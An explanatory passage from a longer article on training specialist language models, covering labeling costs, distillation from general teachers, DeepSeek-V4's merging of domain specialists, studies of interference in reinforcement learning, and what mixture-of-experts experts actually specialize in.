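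The cost of making a specialist depends heavily on who labels the training data. In *Best of Both Worlds* (2026), researchers at Walmart fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, to sort survey responses into 16 topics. Its F1 score was 96 out of 100, compared with 79 for GPT-3.5, but it cost an estimated $11,000, mainly because people had to label the examples. GPT-3.5 handled about 10,000 responses for $16 to $44. Even if RoBERTa ran for free, it would have to sort 2.5 to 6.9 million responses before it became cheaper than GPT-3.5. Accuracy was a better reason than cost to choose RoBERTa, although GPT-3.5 is far behind current general models.

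A general teacher model can remove most of the cost of labeling. Mansuri and colleagues paid about $6 for GPT-4o's labels and one training run, and calculated that their model would break even at about 900 reports a year over three years. Counting all their experimental runs raises the break-even point to about 10,000 reports a year. The $6 excludes the radiologists' work on the 200 reports used to check the model. The calculation also includes only the processor time each report uses, at an estimated 4,500 reports an hour. At that speed, 900 reports would take 12 minutes a year, so the break-even figure holds only if the hospital has plenty of other work for the processor.

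General models make specialists cheaper to build, but also compete with them on price. In *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification*, tuning cost $0.35 and each thousand predictions cost $0.03, compared with $1.30 for GPT-4o. Excluding the cost of labels, the tuned model breaks even after about 280 predictions. *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent* (2026) reports a much smaller relative gap for a system built on a 7B medical model, which costs $0.0072 per case compared with $0.0128 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. That saves $56 a year on the 10,000 annual cases in the paper's example. Recovering $20,000 would take about 3.6 million cases.

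### Narrow skills that need broad training

The specialists in these tests learned from broad data at some stage, either directly or through a teacher. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) tested whether learning a narrow skill can require such data. They gave small networks strings of 64 random bits plus four switches. Each switch selects four of the bits, and the network has to determine whether the selected bits contain an odd or even number of 1s. With all four switches on, it has to do this for 16 bits.

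When the training data included both the 4-bit problems and the 16-bit problem, 27 of 40 networks learned the 16-bit problem within two billion examples, compared with none of the 40 when the data contained only the 16-bit problem. This is likely because a network can learn the four 4-bit problems first and combine their answers, which is far easier than finding the pattern in 16 bits directly.

Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived and note that a self-driving car doesn't need to train on a broad body of text. The experiment shows that broad data can be necessary, but it doesn't show how often. The extra data that helped also consisted of parts of the target skill, so the result supports teaching arithmetic before algebra more than it supports teaching French first.

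They also tried starting with a broad network and removing what a narrow task doesn't need, a method called *pruning*. This was difficult because the skills shared neurons in these networks. When they pruned as much as they could while keeping one skill, the unwanted skill often partly survived. Further training with a penalty that pushed the weights of whole neurons toward zero did separate the skills in this toy setting.

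The researchers tried to strip a real language model, Llama-3.2-1B, of everything except the ability to predict Python code. Removing neurons quickly raised the loss, but a little more training on Python brought it back down. After that training, removing neurons at random worked about as well as removing the ones that seemed least important for Python. If the model had a distinct set of Python neurons, their method did not find it. They could shrink the network fairly easily, but they had no clean way to isolate a single skill. They did not test whether the pruned model had lost its other abilities.

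With the same amount of data, pruning and retraining produced better small Python models than distillation. But the pruned model kept much of its pretraining, while the distilled students started from random weights. Students are usually pretrained before distillation, as DeepSeek's were, so this result doesn't show that the usual method is worse than pruning.

### Which specialists could exist without a generalist

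Distillation itself requires only a better model for the same task. Hinton's teacher for handwritten digits only recognized digits, and the student was trained from scratch. Most of the recent specialists needed more than a better model to learn from.

| Specialist | Needed a general teacher? | Needed a pretrained base? |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton's small digit network | No, a larger digit network | No |
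| DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models | Yes | Yes |
| Head-scan report model | For cheap labels | Yes |
| RoBERTa for survey topics | No, human labels | Yes |
| 110M model for anxiety posts | No, forum names served as labels | Yes |

A teacher model is easiest to replace when the task is labeling. Radiologists could have labeled the 2,000 head-scan reports themselves, though it would have cost more. DeepSeek's teacher would have been much harder to replace, because people would have had to write out long chains of reasoning, and reinforcement learning without a teacher gave much weaker results.

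A pretrained base is harder to do without, though it doesn't have to be large. The model for anxiety posts has 110 million weights, and its extra pretraining on mental-health text added only 0.7 points, so most of its ability came from general pretraining and the labeled posts. Huynh and Pham also tested an older kind of classifier that uses word counts and needs no teacher or base. Such classifiers are still an option for simple sorting tasks, but they can't write or reason.

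A developer can train a small model from scratch instead of using someone else's base model, but that usually still requires broad data. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) found that mixing 1% to 5% specialized data into pretraining, with the rest still general, worked better than general pretraining followed by fine-tuning. Training a 1B model this way costs more than fine-tuning a 3B model, but the 1B model is cheaper to run.

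Specialist models can also be teachers. Tu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation*, adapted the general model Qwen3-8B to fields such as chemistry, then trained student models on the reasoning those specialists generated. The further a specialist diverged from the original model, the more general ability it tended to lose, and its students inherited the same trade-off. Some developers also distill several specialists back into one general model.

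Once trained, a small specialist can run without its teacher model. A hospital could keep using its report classifier for years after GPT-4o was withdrawn. But to improve the next version by distillation, the hospital would need a better teacher, so it would still depend on some company finding it worthwhile to train general models.

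## DeepSeek-V4: specialists trained apart and merged into one model

Distillation can also turn several specialists into one general model. DeepSeek (2026) used it this way to build the two models in its V4 series. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them for each token, while V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. DeepSeek calls the separately trained specialists "experts", but they are whole models, unrelated to the experts inside each network.

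### How DeepSeek trained and merged its specialists

The process has four steps.

1. Pretrain a base model on more than 32 trillion tokens.
2. For each domain, such as mathematics, coding, agent work or instruction following, take a separate copy of the base model and fine-tune it on high-quality examples from that domain.
3. Continue training each copy with reinforcement learning on its own domain, using rewards designed for that domain.
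4. Train a single student by on-policy distillation, with more than ten of these specialists as its teachers.

The reinforcement learning method in step 3 is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same problem, and the method compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and answers with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If one answer in four is correct, it gets +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, the model learns nothing from the comparison.

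Software can determine the reward for a program by running it against tests, and for a mathematical answer by comparing it with a known one. For work that is harder to check, the model in training also grades the answers against written criteria, and DeepSeek trains its grading along with its answers. The company also trained specialists to reason at different lengths, so the teachers can differ in how much they write as well as in subject.

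In step 4, the student writes its own answer to, say, a mathematics problem. The mathematics specialist then reads that answer and, at every position, computes the probabilities it would have given to each possible next token. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the specialist's. The full objective is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\big)$$

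where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_{E_i}$ is teacher $i$ and $w_i$ is that teacher's weight. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. At a single position, with student probabilities $p$ and teacher probabilities $q$, it is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The loss weights each possible token $v$ by the student's probability of writing it. Researchers call this the *reverse* KL because the usual distillation loss uses the teacher's probabilities instead. The choice of weights matters when the student can't match the teacher exactly. For example, a proof might continue by either of two sound methods or with an error.

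| | First method | Second method | Error | Reverse KL | Forward KL (teacher's weighting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Student A | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 1.59 |
| Student B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.31 |

Student A uses only one of the two sound methods. Student B uses both, but makes the error 30% of the time. Reverse KL favors A and forward KL favors B. A is clearly better when a model has to produce one good answer.

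The student learns from its own text because it will have to continue its own text when people use it. If it makes a wrong turn halfway through a solution, the specialist's probabilities at the next position show how to recover, which the specialist's own solutions would rarely do. Comparing the student with the specialist at every token also gives more detailed feedback than ordinary reinforcement learning, where a 5,000-token answer may earn only one score.

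One version of the method saves computing resources by comparing the student and teacher only on the tokens the student generated. DeepSeek rejected it because its estimates are noisy and often make training unstable. DeepSeek instead compares the two models' probabilities over the entire vocabulary, which took considerable engineering because there were so many large teachers.

### Other developers that merge specialists

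DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, also had specialists, but its training included a stage of mixed reinforcement learning, in which one model is trained on all the domains together. DeepSeek replaced that stage with on-policy distillation in V4. It says this largely avoids the performance loss that often comes with mixed reinforcement learning or with combining the specialists' weights directly.

According to *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), the developers of GLM-4.5 and MiMo-V2-Flash had already run reinforcement learning on each domain separately and then merged the results, while those of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 mixed the domains in training. The paper suggests that developers like distillation because they can change how much weight a teacher gets, or the training schedule, during the merge. *Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) adds two more models made by merging specialists,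 Moonshot's Kimi K3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. NVIDIA also used an earlier version of the student as a teacher for subjects that no specialist covered, so that the student would not forget them.

### Whether the domains need separate training

*To Mix or To Merge* compares the two approaches on a model with 4 billion weights. The researchers fine-tuned it on 14 million examples, then used 400 steps of reinforcement learning each to train five specialists in mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and agent work. They merged the specialists by on-policy distillation. Separately, they trained one model on all five domains at once for 1,000 steps.

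| Test | Specialist in that domain | Merged model | Mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.7 | 80.6 | 81.2 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 70.4 | 74.5 | 73.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (coding) | 65.0 | 63.3 | 63.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 53.8 | 55.2 | 53.6 |
| IFBench (instruction following) | 59.5 | 59.2 | 61.2 |
| BFCL v3 (tool use) | 59.1 | 61.4 | 60.7 |

Across all nine tests, the merged model averaged 61.6 and the mixed model 61.2. The mixed model took about 10,050 hours of processor time, 58.3% of the 17,230 hours for the specialists and the merge. Much of that difference arose because the researchers gave the five specialists 2,000 steps in total and the mixed model 1,000. When they cut each specialist to 200 steps to make the totals equal, the merged model scored 57.0, compared with 61.2 for the mixed model.

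The mathematics specialist scored 58.5 on GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark, beating the science specialist, probably because the questions involve so much calculation. Training on any one of the other four domains alone did not improve tool use, yet both combined models did better at it than the agent specialist. Models with similar averages can also differ on individual problems. The mixed model solved one AIME 2025 problem 91% of the time, compared with 42% for the mathematics specialist, and another 58% of the time, compared with 81%.

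The mixed model did much worse than the merged model at checking its own work, a weakness that did not show up in the nine tests. The researchers showed each model the reasoning from one of its own answers, without the final answer, and asked whether it was enough to support a correct one. The merged model scored 81.0 on average. The mixed model scored 58.1, down from 83.3 before reinforcement learning, and only 27.5 on instruction-following tasks. The researchers used just one wording of the request, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

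### Why other studies found more interference

Several other 2026 studies found clear interference in reinforcement learning. In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (Ding, Xiong and Yang, 2026), a 4B model was trained on coding, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, in that order. Its mathematics score was 66.5 after the mathematics stage, 59.9 after question answering and 57.7 after creative writing, which was lower than before the mathematics stage began.

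A short period of retraining on mathematics problems raised the score to 66.0, so the model had evidently kept most of what it learned. Ding and colleagues also found that mathematics and question answering mostly changed different neurons but relied on many of the same ones. Later training could therefore disrupt mathematics without directly overwriting the weights that mathematics training had changed most. The cosine between the two domains' gradients, a common measure of conflict, was near zero over the whole network and so did not predict this interference.

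Zhang, Wu and Lu (2026), in *CARE-RL*, tested how training order affects Qwen3-4B. They trained it first on instruction following, then on mathematics and chat in either order. Both versions averaged 48.3, but the model that finished with mathematics scored 2.0 points higher in mathematics and 2.8 lower in chat. Training on a mix of all three domains averaged 47.8, and distillation from the best checkpoints for each domain averaged 49.8. Their own method, which limits how far later training can undo earlier changes, did slightly better than that without distillation.

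The starting model and the training method matter too. In *One Step, One Lead*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two models on mathematics, coding, instruction following and open-ended chat together. Qwen3-30B-A3B's coding score fell from 0.331 to 0.260, while its mathematics and chat scores improved. Qwen3-8B-Base, which started with much lower scores, improved in all four domains. The researchers then changed the larger model's training to give one domain the most weight at each step and to discourage updates that partly reversed the previous one. Its coding score rose to 0.453 on the same mixture of data, so the original drop was not an unavoidable result of combining these domains.

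These differences explain much of the apparent disagreement with *To Mix or To Merge*. Mathematics problems keep appearing in mixed training, so a decline in mathematics can be corrected soon, whereas in sequential training it can grow until training returns to mathematics. All five domains in *To Mix or To Merge* had answers that software could check, and three relied heavily on step-by-step reasoning. Training in chat and creative writing rewards different qualities, often as judged by another model. This difference can't be the whole explanation, though, since about three quarters of the drop that Ding and colleagues measured in mathematics came during the question-answering stage.

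Separate training is one way to manage interference. It also lets a team give each domain its own schedule and rewards, and retrain a weak specialist without repeating the others' reinforcement learning. But the results do not rule out a single model learning all the domains together.

### How much of the specialists' improvement survives

The quickest way to merge specialists is to combine their weights, which requires no further training. If $\theta_0$ holds the weights of the model they all started from and $\theta_k$ those of specialist $k$, the merged weights are

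$$\theta = \theta_0 + \sum_k \alpha_k (\theta_k - \theta_0)$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the fraction of each specialist's changes to keep. A plain average of six specialists and their starting model keeps one seventh. If one specialist raised a weight by 0.7 and the others left it alone, the merged weight is 0.1 higher. If a second specialist lowered it by 0.7, the two changes cancel. A refinement called TIES keeps only the largest changes and, where specialists moved a weight in opposite directions, follows the dominant one.

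Liang and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, compared this approach with distillation. They trained six specialists from a version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, two for business tasks and one each for instruction following, perception, general reasoning and reasoning in a particular domain. Each underwent large-scale fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. The specialists averaged 73.67 on their own domains, compared with 70.10 for the model they started from. How much of that improvement the merged model kept varied greatly with the method.

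| Method | Average score | Share of the improvement retained |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' correct answers | 70.48 | 10.7% |
| Distillation on text written by the specialists | 70.96 | 24.2% |
| Basic on-policy distillation | 71.17 | 30.0% |
| TIES, the best weight merging | 71.61 | 42.3% |
| Best earlier on-policy method | 72.95 | 79.8% |
| *Branch and Consolidate* | 73.57 | 97.0% |

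Basic on-policy distillation, in which the student learns from its own text, retained less than TIES did. Liang and colleagues attribute this to how far their specialists had moved from the starting model. At a typical position, the general-reasoning specialist and the starting model shared only about 22 of their 32 most probable tokens. A student has trouble using a teacher's feedback when the teacher favors tokens to which the student assigns little probability.

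They therefore began distillation from a plain average of the weights, which brought the student closer to all six specialists. They selected problems that a specialist could solve and the starting model could not. They also gave every specialist equal influence, because otherwise general reasoning, with answers of about 5,500 tokens, would have counted five times as much as perception, with answers of about 1,100. They kept a frozen copy of the averaged model as an additional teacher to stop the student from drifting too far.

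This first stage retained 91.3% of the improvement. Retention fell to 60.7% without equal influence, to 60.8% without the frozen teacher, and to 44.6% when forward KL replaced reverse KL. After the first stage, the student was still well behind the general reasoning specialist, so Liang and colleagues mixed that specialist's weights back in and trained for ten more updates, which raised retention to 97.0%. The final student outscored the perception specialist in perception, 62.90 to 61.63, and was slightly behind the specialists in the other five domains.

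The percentages make the differences look larger than they are. The specialists had improved by only 3.57 points on average, so the gap between retaining 42.3% and 97.0% of that improvement is about two points. The company also used only its internal tests in four of the six domains. But Liang and colleagues got a similar result with public models and tests, and their specialists had improved much more. Their starting model averaged 44.1, five specialists in medicine, law, finance, instruction following and tool use averaged 71.0, and the merged student averaged 70.4. The student beat the tool-use specialist, 69.3 to 66.7, but trailed the medical specialist, 77.3 to 80.7.

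Weight merging often does better than it did for Liang and colleagues. In *To Mix or To Merge*, TIES averaged 61.0, almost as much as distillation. In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an equal-weight merge of five specialists that process images and text closed 74% of the gap between the base model and the best specialist in each domain. Two of those specialists had started from models already fine-tuned on all five domains, which probably made the merge easier. One of them averaged 68.4 by itself, higher than the merged model's 67.6. Fifty updates of on-policy distillation then raised the merged model to 69.8.

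### Tasks the specialists never practiced

All these recovery figures come from tests in the domains that the specialists trained on. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, tested harder tasks and tasks that combine several skills. They began with a small model that had learned arithmetic problems of 2 to 10 operations. A teacher trained further on problems of 11 to 14 operations, and a student learned from that teacher on the same kind of problems. The student recovered 93% to 96% of the teacher's improvement on those problems, but only 76% to 86% on problems of 15 to 17 operations, which neither had practiced.

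Wang and colleagues trained three specialists on different sets of mathematics problems and merged them in various combinations into Qwen3-8B students. On harder competition problems, these students scored an average of 11.2 points below the original Qwen3-8B, while mixed reinforcement learning led to a loss of 15.7 points. The specialists had also become worse at these problems, which partly explains the students' losses. But students taught by the larger and stronger Qwen3-32B, each trained on one of the same three sets, also lost about 3 points on average, so the specialists' weakness was not the only cause.

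Combining skills was also difficult. One student learned from a coding teacher and a long-document teacher, and improved on separate tests of each skill. But on questions about code in long documents, it scored 44.0, the same as before training, while its teachers scored 50.0 and 58.0. Across three such combinations, the students scored 18% to 24% below the best teacher. Some of the gap is expected, because these teachers came from outside the student's training and were generally stronger models. Mixed reinforcement learning had a similar gap, averaging 26% compared with 24% for distillation, which suggests that merging was not the main problem.

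The range of training problems seems to matter more. One of the three sets consisted only of school-level word problems. When Wang and colleagues replaced 10% of that set with more varied mathematics, the student of Qwen3-32B beat the original Qwen3-8B on all five mathematics tests, including the competition problems. DeepSeek and other large developers presumably use far more varied data than these experiments did, so their merged models may lose less. Even if a merged model matches each specialist on that specialist's tests, it may not be able to combine their skills.

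### Why developers release one model

Developers could keep the specialists and add a router that sends each request to the right one. With Liang and colleagues' six specialists, a perfect router would have averaged 73.67, only 0.10 points more than the merged student, and the company would have had to store and run six models. Routing also works poorly when a request needs several specialists, such as reading a long contract and then writing a program based on it. The merged model may not be especially good at such a request, but it has been trained in both skills.

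V4 also does several small jobs that chatbots usually assign to a separate model, such as deciding whether to search the web and writing the search queries. A special marker in V4's input triggers each job. A separate model would have to process the whole conversation again, but V4 reuses the intermediate numbers it has already computed. This shortens the wait for an answer and saves DeepSeek from maintaining a second model. It also weakens the case for using small specialists in agents for short jobs that depend on a long input, because processing the input can take more computation than the job itself.

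These pipelines use specialization as a stage of training and produce an integrated model. The specialists depend on a general model because each starts as a copy of the same pretrained base. Liang and colleagues' method requires a shared base because it averages the specialists' weights before distillation. They have since used it to merge dozens of specialists, and report that training long enough for the slowest domains is becoming expensive.

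## Mixture-of-experts models: what the experts specialize in

DeepSeek merges its specialists into a single model, but that model is a mixture of experts, so it is still divided internally, as are many of the other large models in these comparisons. If each expert handled one subject, such a model would be closer to a collection of narrow systems than to an integrated general one.

### How one layer works

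A language model is mostly a stack of layers, each with two main parts. The attention part lets a token take in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward part then separately processes each token's vector, the list of numbers that represents the token at that point. A mixture of experts replaces the single feed-forward network with several parallel ones. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) describes what happens to a token's vector $x$ in Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral.

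1. The router multiplies $x$ by a small matrix of learned weights, which gives one score for each expert.
2. It keeps the $k$ highest scores and discards the rest.
3. It converts the remaining scores into weights that add up to 1.
4. The layer runs only the $k$ chosen experts on $x$ and adds up their outputs in proportion to the weights.

In symbols,

$$y = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} g_i\, E_i(x), \qquad g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in \mathcal{T}} e^{s_j}}$$

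where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of chosen experts, $s_i$ is the score of expert $i$ and $E_i(x)$ is its output.

Suppose four experts get scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and $k = 2$. The router keeps the first two. Since $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^1 \approx 2.72$, their weights are $7.39/10.11 = 0.73$ and $2.72/10.11 = 0.27$. If the first expert outputs 10 at some position in the vector and the second outputs 20, the layer's output there is about 12.7. The other two experts are not run on this token, although the router may choose them for the next one. Some models calculate the weights from all four scores before discarding the lower two, which would give the first two experts weights of 0.64 and 0.24.

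The router makes a new choice for every token at every mixture-of-experts layer. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba that several recent studies have examined, has 48 of these layers. Each layer has 128 experts and uses 8 of them per token, so one token passes through 384 of the model's 6,144 experts. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (Bar Joseph, Arvatz and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's size as 30.5 billion weights, with 3.3 billion active for each token. A token uses about 11% of the weights but only 6% of the experts, because it also passes through the attention layers and other parts that all tokens share.

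Adding experts while keeping $k$ fixed gives the model more weights with almost the same computation per token. In the translation studies, a larger network reduced interference among languages, but every token had to pass through all of it. Routing avoids most of that extra computation. Mixtral stores 47 billion weights and uses 13 billion per token. It scored 70.6% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, compared with 69.9% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which uses all its weights on every token. On a programming test, Mixtral scored 40.2% and Llama 2 70B scored 29.3%. The models also had different training data, so the differences in scores can't all be attributed to routing. Routing doesn't save memory in the same way, because the computer has to keep all 47 billion weights ready.

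Without some correction, training tends to settle on a few experts. An expert that happens to receive more tokens early on improves faster, which earns it higher scores and still more tokens, while the rest barely learn. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for uneven use. A common version, from Google's Switch Transformer, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{balance}} = \alpha N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

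where $N$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the share of tokens that go to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the average probability the router gives it. With four equally used experts, the penalty is $\alpha$. If one expert gets everything, it is $4\alpha$.

The coefficient $\alpha$ is hard to set. When Bar Joseph and colleagues continued training an existing model, a value of 0.02 made the loss jump, and zero left the routing mostly unchanged. They settled on 0.002. *DeepSeek* (2025), a survey of that company's models, describes another method of balancing the load, which gives each expert its own bias when the router ranks the scores.

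### From dividing tasks to adding capacity

Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues introduced mixtures of experts in 1991 to reduce interference. They trained several small networks alongside a gating network, which learned how much weight to give each one for a given input. Different small networks came to handle different parts of a vowel-recognition task.

Shazeer and colleagues at Google gave the design its modern form in 2017. By then its main purpose was to make very large networks efficient (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, *RouterInterp*, 2026), although other researchers hoped that routing would also make networks easier to understand. Training doesn't require experts to specialize in recognizable subjects. The router learns whatever choices lower the loss, within the limits of load balancing.

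*DeepSeekMoE* (2024) proposed making experts more specialized by making them smaller. With 16 experts and two used per token, there are 120 possible combinations. Splitting each expert into four and using eight per token takes about the same computation but allows 4,426,165,368 combinations. The design also has *shared experts*, which process every token. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), these hold common knowledge so that the other experts don't each have to store it. Each token uses correspondingly fewer of the other experts, which keeps the amount of computation constant.

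### Whether experts correspond to subjects

Jiang and colleagues looked for subject experts in Mixtral by counting which experts the router chose for different parts of the Pile, a large collection of text from labeled sources. Physics and mathematics papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers had very similar distributions of experts at the first, middle and last layers. Only a set of artificially generated mathematics problems differed slightly. The router seemed to respond more to the form of the text than to its subject. For example, the word "self" in Python programs often went to the same expert, and indentation in code always did.

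*OpenMoE* (2024) reports similar results for another open model. Most of its experts showed no preference for a domain, while many individual tokens went to the same few experts regardless of context. Specialization was clearer among natural languages and for mathematics.

By contrast, *OLMoE* (2024) found that experts specialized by domain in a model with 64 experts per layer, eight of them active for each token. It measured the percentage of each domain's tokens that each expert processed, which would be 12.5% by chance. One expert in the first layer processed nearly 100% of the tokens from arXiv papers, and many others were well above or below chance for particular sources. The same measure gave values close to chance for Mixtral, so the conflicting findings partly reflect a real difference between the models. *OLMoE* suggests that Mixtral's developers made its experts by copying parts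 of an existing model, so they all started out the same.

Measuring specialization by the share of a domain's tokens that an expert receives can make the expert look narrower than it is. Suppose 2% of all tokens are legal text, and one expert receives all of them plus 12% of the rest. It scores 100% for law, even though legal text makes up only about 15% of what it processes. Removing this expert would affect legal text most, but it would also affect the 12% of other tokens it processes.

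Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, tested usefulness more directly. They looked for experts that are often active on mathematics questions and mainly process the tokens that matter most to the model's predictions. Then they tripled the routing weight of the top-ranked expert. When tested on a tenth of the mathematics questions from a harder version of MMLU, all ten models improved, by 3% to 45%. They conclude that domain experts exist. The result shows that some experts are especially useful for mathematics, but the same experts could be just as useful for something else.

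### Small tasks and unrelated topics

Two studies from 2026 looked at what individual experts do, and reached different conclusions about how narrow they are.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue that most experts perform small, specific operations. They first looked at neurons, the individual units inside an expert. They trained simple classifiers to detect each of 58 concepts, such as parts of speech or elements of code, from the activity of 1 to 64 neurons. In mixtures of experts, one neuron was often nearly enough, whereas ordinary networks usually needed several. The advantage was larger in models that use a smaller fraction of their experts. Part of this advantage may come from the selection method, because they reported the best expert for each concept, and a model with dozens of experts per layer offers many more candidates.

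A language model then labeled hundreds of experts. For each one, it read the 20 passages in which the expert had changed a token's vector the most and wrote a one-sentence description. A second language model used the description to distinguish 10 passages in which the expert was active from 10 in which it wasn't. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 on F1. One expert in OLMoE closed brackets in LaTeX, the typesetting language for mathematics, and another continued chemical names with endings like "-amine". A few experts specialized in subjects, including one in patents and legal documents. An expert in Qwen3 responded to the names of Iranian provinces, counties and districts.

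To check whether the labels described real effects, Herbst and colleagues wrote new sentences for 30 experts. For an expert whose label suggested it completed common idioms, they might write a sentence containing "the elephant in the room" and test whether the expert made "room" more likely. Each expert was usually among the top eight contributors to the target word in sentences written for it, and the router left it out about 80% of the time on sentences written for other experts.

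Their last measure scores, from 0 to 1, how much the mix of vocabulary an expert handles or promotes differs from its layer's average. They varied the grouping of the vocabulary from 10 broad clusters to 5,000 narrow ones. In OLMoE's late layers, promoted words scored far higher with narrow clusters, which they take as evidence that experts specialize in small tasks rather than broad subjects. This evidence is weaker than the labeled examples, because narrow clusters tend to raise such a score automatically by revealing differences that broad ones average out.

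Lasy and colleagues argue that each expert covers many small, largely unrelated topics. They used *sparse autoencoders*, separate networks that split a model's internal vector into features, many of which match a recognizable concept. For every expert in one layer, they took the 20 features that best predicted whether the router would choose it, had a language model describe each feature, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert devoted to one subject would have all 20 features in a single cluster. On average, an expert's features fell into 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b, a smaller relative of gpt-oss-120b, and 10.8 in OLMoE. Random assignment would give about 16.6, so each expert's topics were somewhat related. But one expert responded to both C++ preprocessor commands and herbs and spices, and another to medical conditions and electronic components.

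They give two possible reasons why one expert handles unrelated topics. First, this may reduce interference, because topics that rarely occur together can share an expert without getting in each other's way. Second, load balancing could cause the mixing, because training has to keep every expert busy even when a batch of text covers only a few subjects. The second reason depends on small batches. OLMoE trained on batches of 4 million tokens, which probably cover a great many subjects, so the first reason seems more convincing for that model.

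Lasy and colleagues also repeated the Mixtral analysis on gpt-oss-20b, using 10 million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile. A few experts received far more than a proportional share of code or scientific papers, but most received text from each source roughly in proportion to its share of the total.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Herbst and colleagues described each expert from the passages where it had the most effect, then tested the descriptions on similar passages, with 50% positive examples. Lasy and colleagues tested descriptions on anything the router might send to an expert, with 15% positive examples. On this broader test, descriptions made by Herbst's method scored 0.38 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 for OLMoE, compared with 0.49 and 0.60 for descriptions built from many features. Always guessing "active" would score 0.67 on the balanced test but only 0.26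 on the broader one. An expert can therefore have one clear function where its effect is strongest and still do many other things.

### Specialization among neurons

In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) scored individual neurons within the experts. Each neuron's score was the product of three quantities: how strongly it was active on a given text, the routing weight of its expert, and the size of its effect on the output. For each of six models, they then listed the top-scoring 6.25% of neurons in each layer for chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code.

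Two samples from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of their top neurons, on average across each model. Samples from different domains shared 15% to 24%, compared with about 6% by chance. Neurons therefore divide clearly by subject, even though the division doesn't follow the boundaries between experts. Neurons that were important to only one domain did tend to cluster, with 13% to 23% of experts containing 66% to 83% of them. These experts also received more tokens from that domain than from others. Most of them still served several domains, which is why counting tokens per expert can show either a preference or almost none.

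The top neurons varied with format as well as subject. Written answers and multiple-choice questions on the same kind of content shared only 35% of their top neurons on average, while two samples in the same format shared over 60%. Some apparent subject experts may therefore specialize in a type of exercise.

Zhou and colleagues then deleted the neurons that were least important across all the domains. With 75% of the neurons in the experts left, the models kept 91% to 98% of their original performance. With 50% left, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored only 4.0% on a set of short programming problems. It scored 66.8% when the researchers chose which half to keep based on only five domains that require written answers. Michaud and colleagues could find no distinct set of Python neurons in a small ordinary model. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the choice of neurons clearly mattered, though the model still needed half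 of them.

### What more training in Hebrew changed

Languages are easier to tell apart than subjects, which makes them a good test of how experts divide up the work. Bar Joseph and colleagues ran matching Hebrew and English passages through two models and compared how much weight the router gave each expert in the two languages:

$$\text{index} = \frac{a_{\text{Hebrew}} - a_{\text{English}}}{a_{\text{Hebrew}} + a_{\text{English}}}$$

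They counted an expert as language-specific if the index was above 0.1 or below −0.1, meaning one language got at least 22% more weight than the other. They then continued pretraining both models on text that was 60% Hebrew and 40% English.

| Model | Hebrew experts | English experts | Shared between languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, original | 28 | 44 | 56 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, after more training | 22 | 19 | 87 |
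| Nemotron-3-Nano, original | 18 | 16 | 94 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano, after more training | 0 | 1 | 127 |

Further training on Hebrew reduced the number of experts specialized in Hebrew. In the last layers of the original models, the router concentrated Hebrew tokens in a small group of experts and spread English tokens more evenly. After the extra training, the router spread Hebrew tokens across more experts, and scores on Hebrew tests generally improved. Separate experts for a language may therefore be a sign that the model has not learned it well, at least when the original training data included little of that language.

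The counts in the table should be read with caution because each one averages the experts with the same number across all layers, even though expert 5 in one layer and expert 5 in the next are unrelated networks. One expert's strong specialization in Hebrew could disappear in the average. The finding about the last layers doesn't have this problem, because the researchers calculated it for each layer separately.

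### Whether routing concedes the case for specialization

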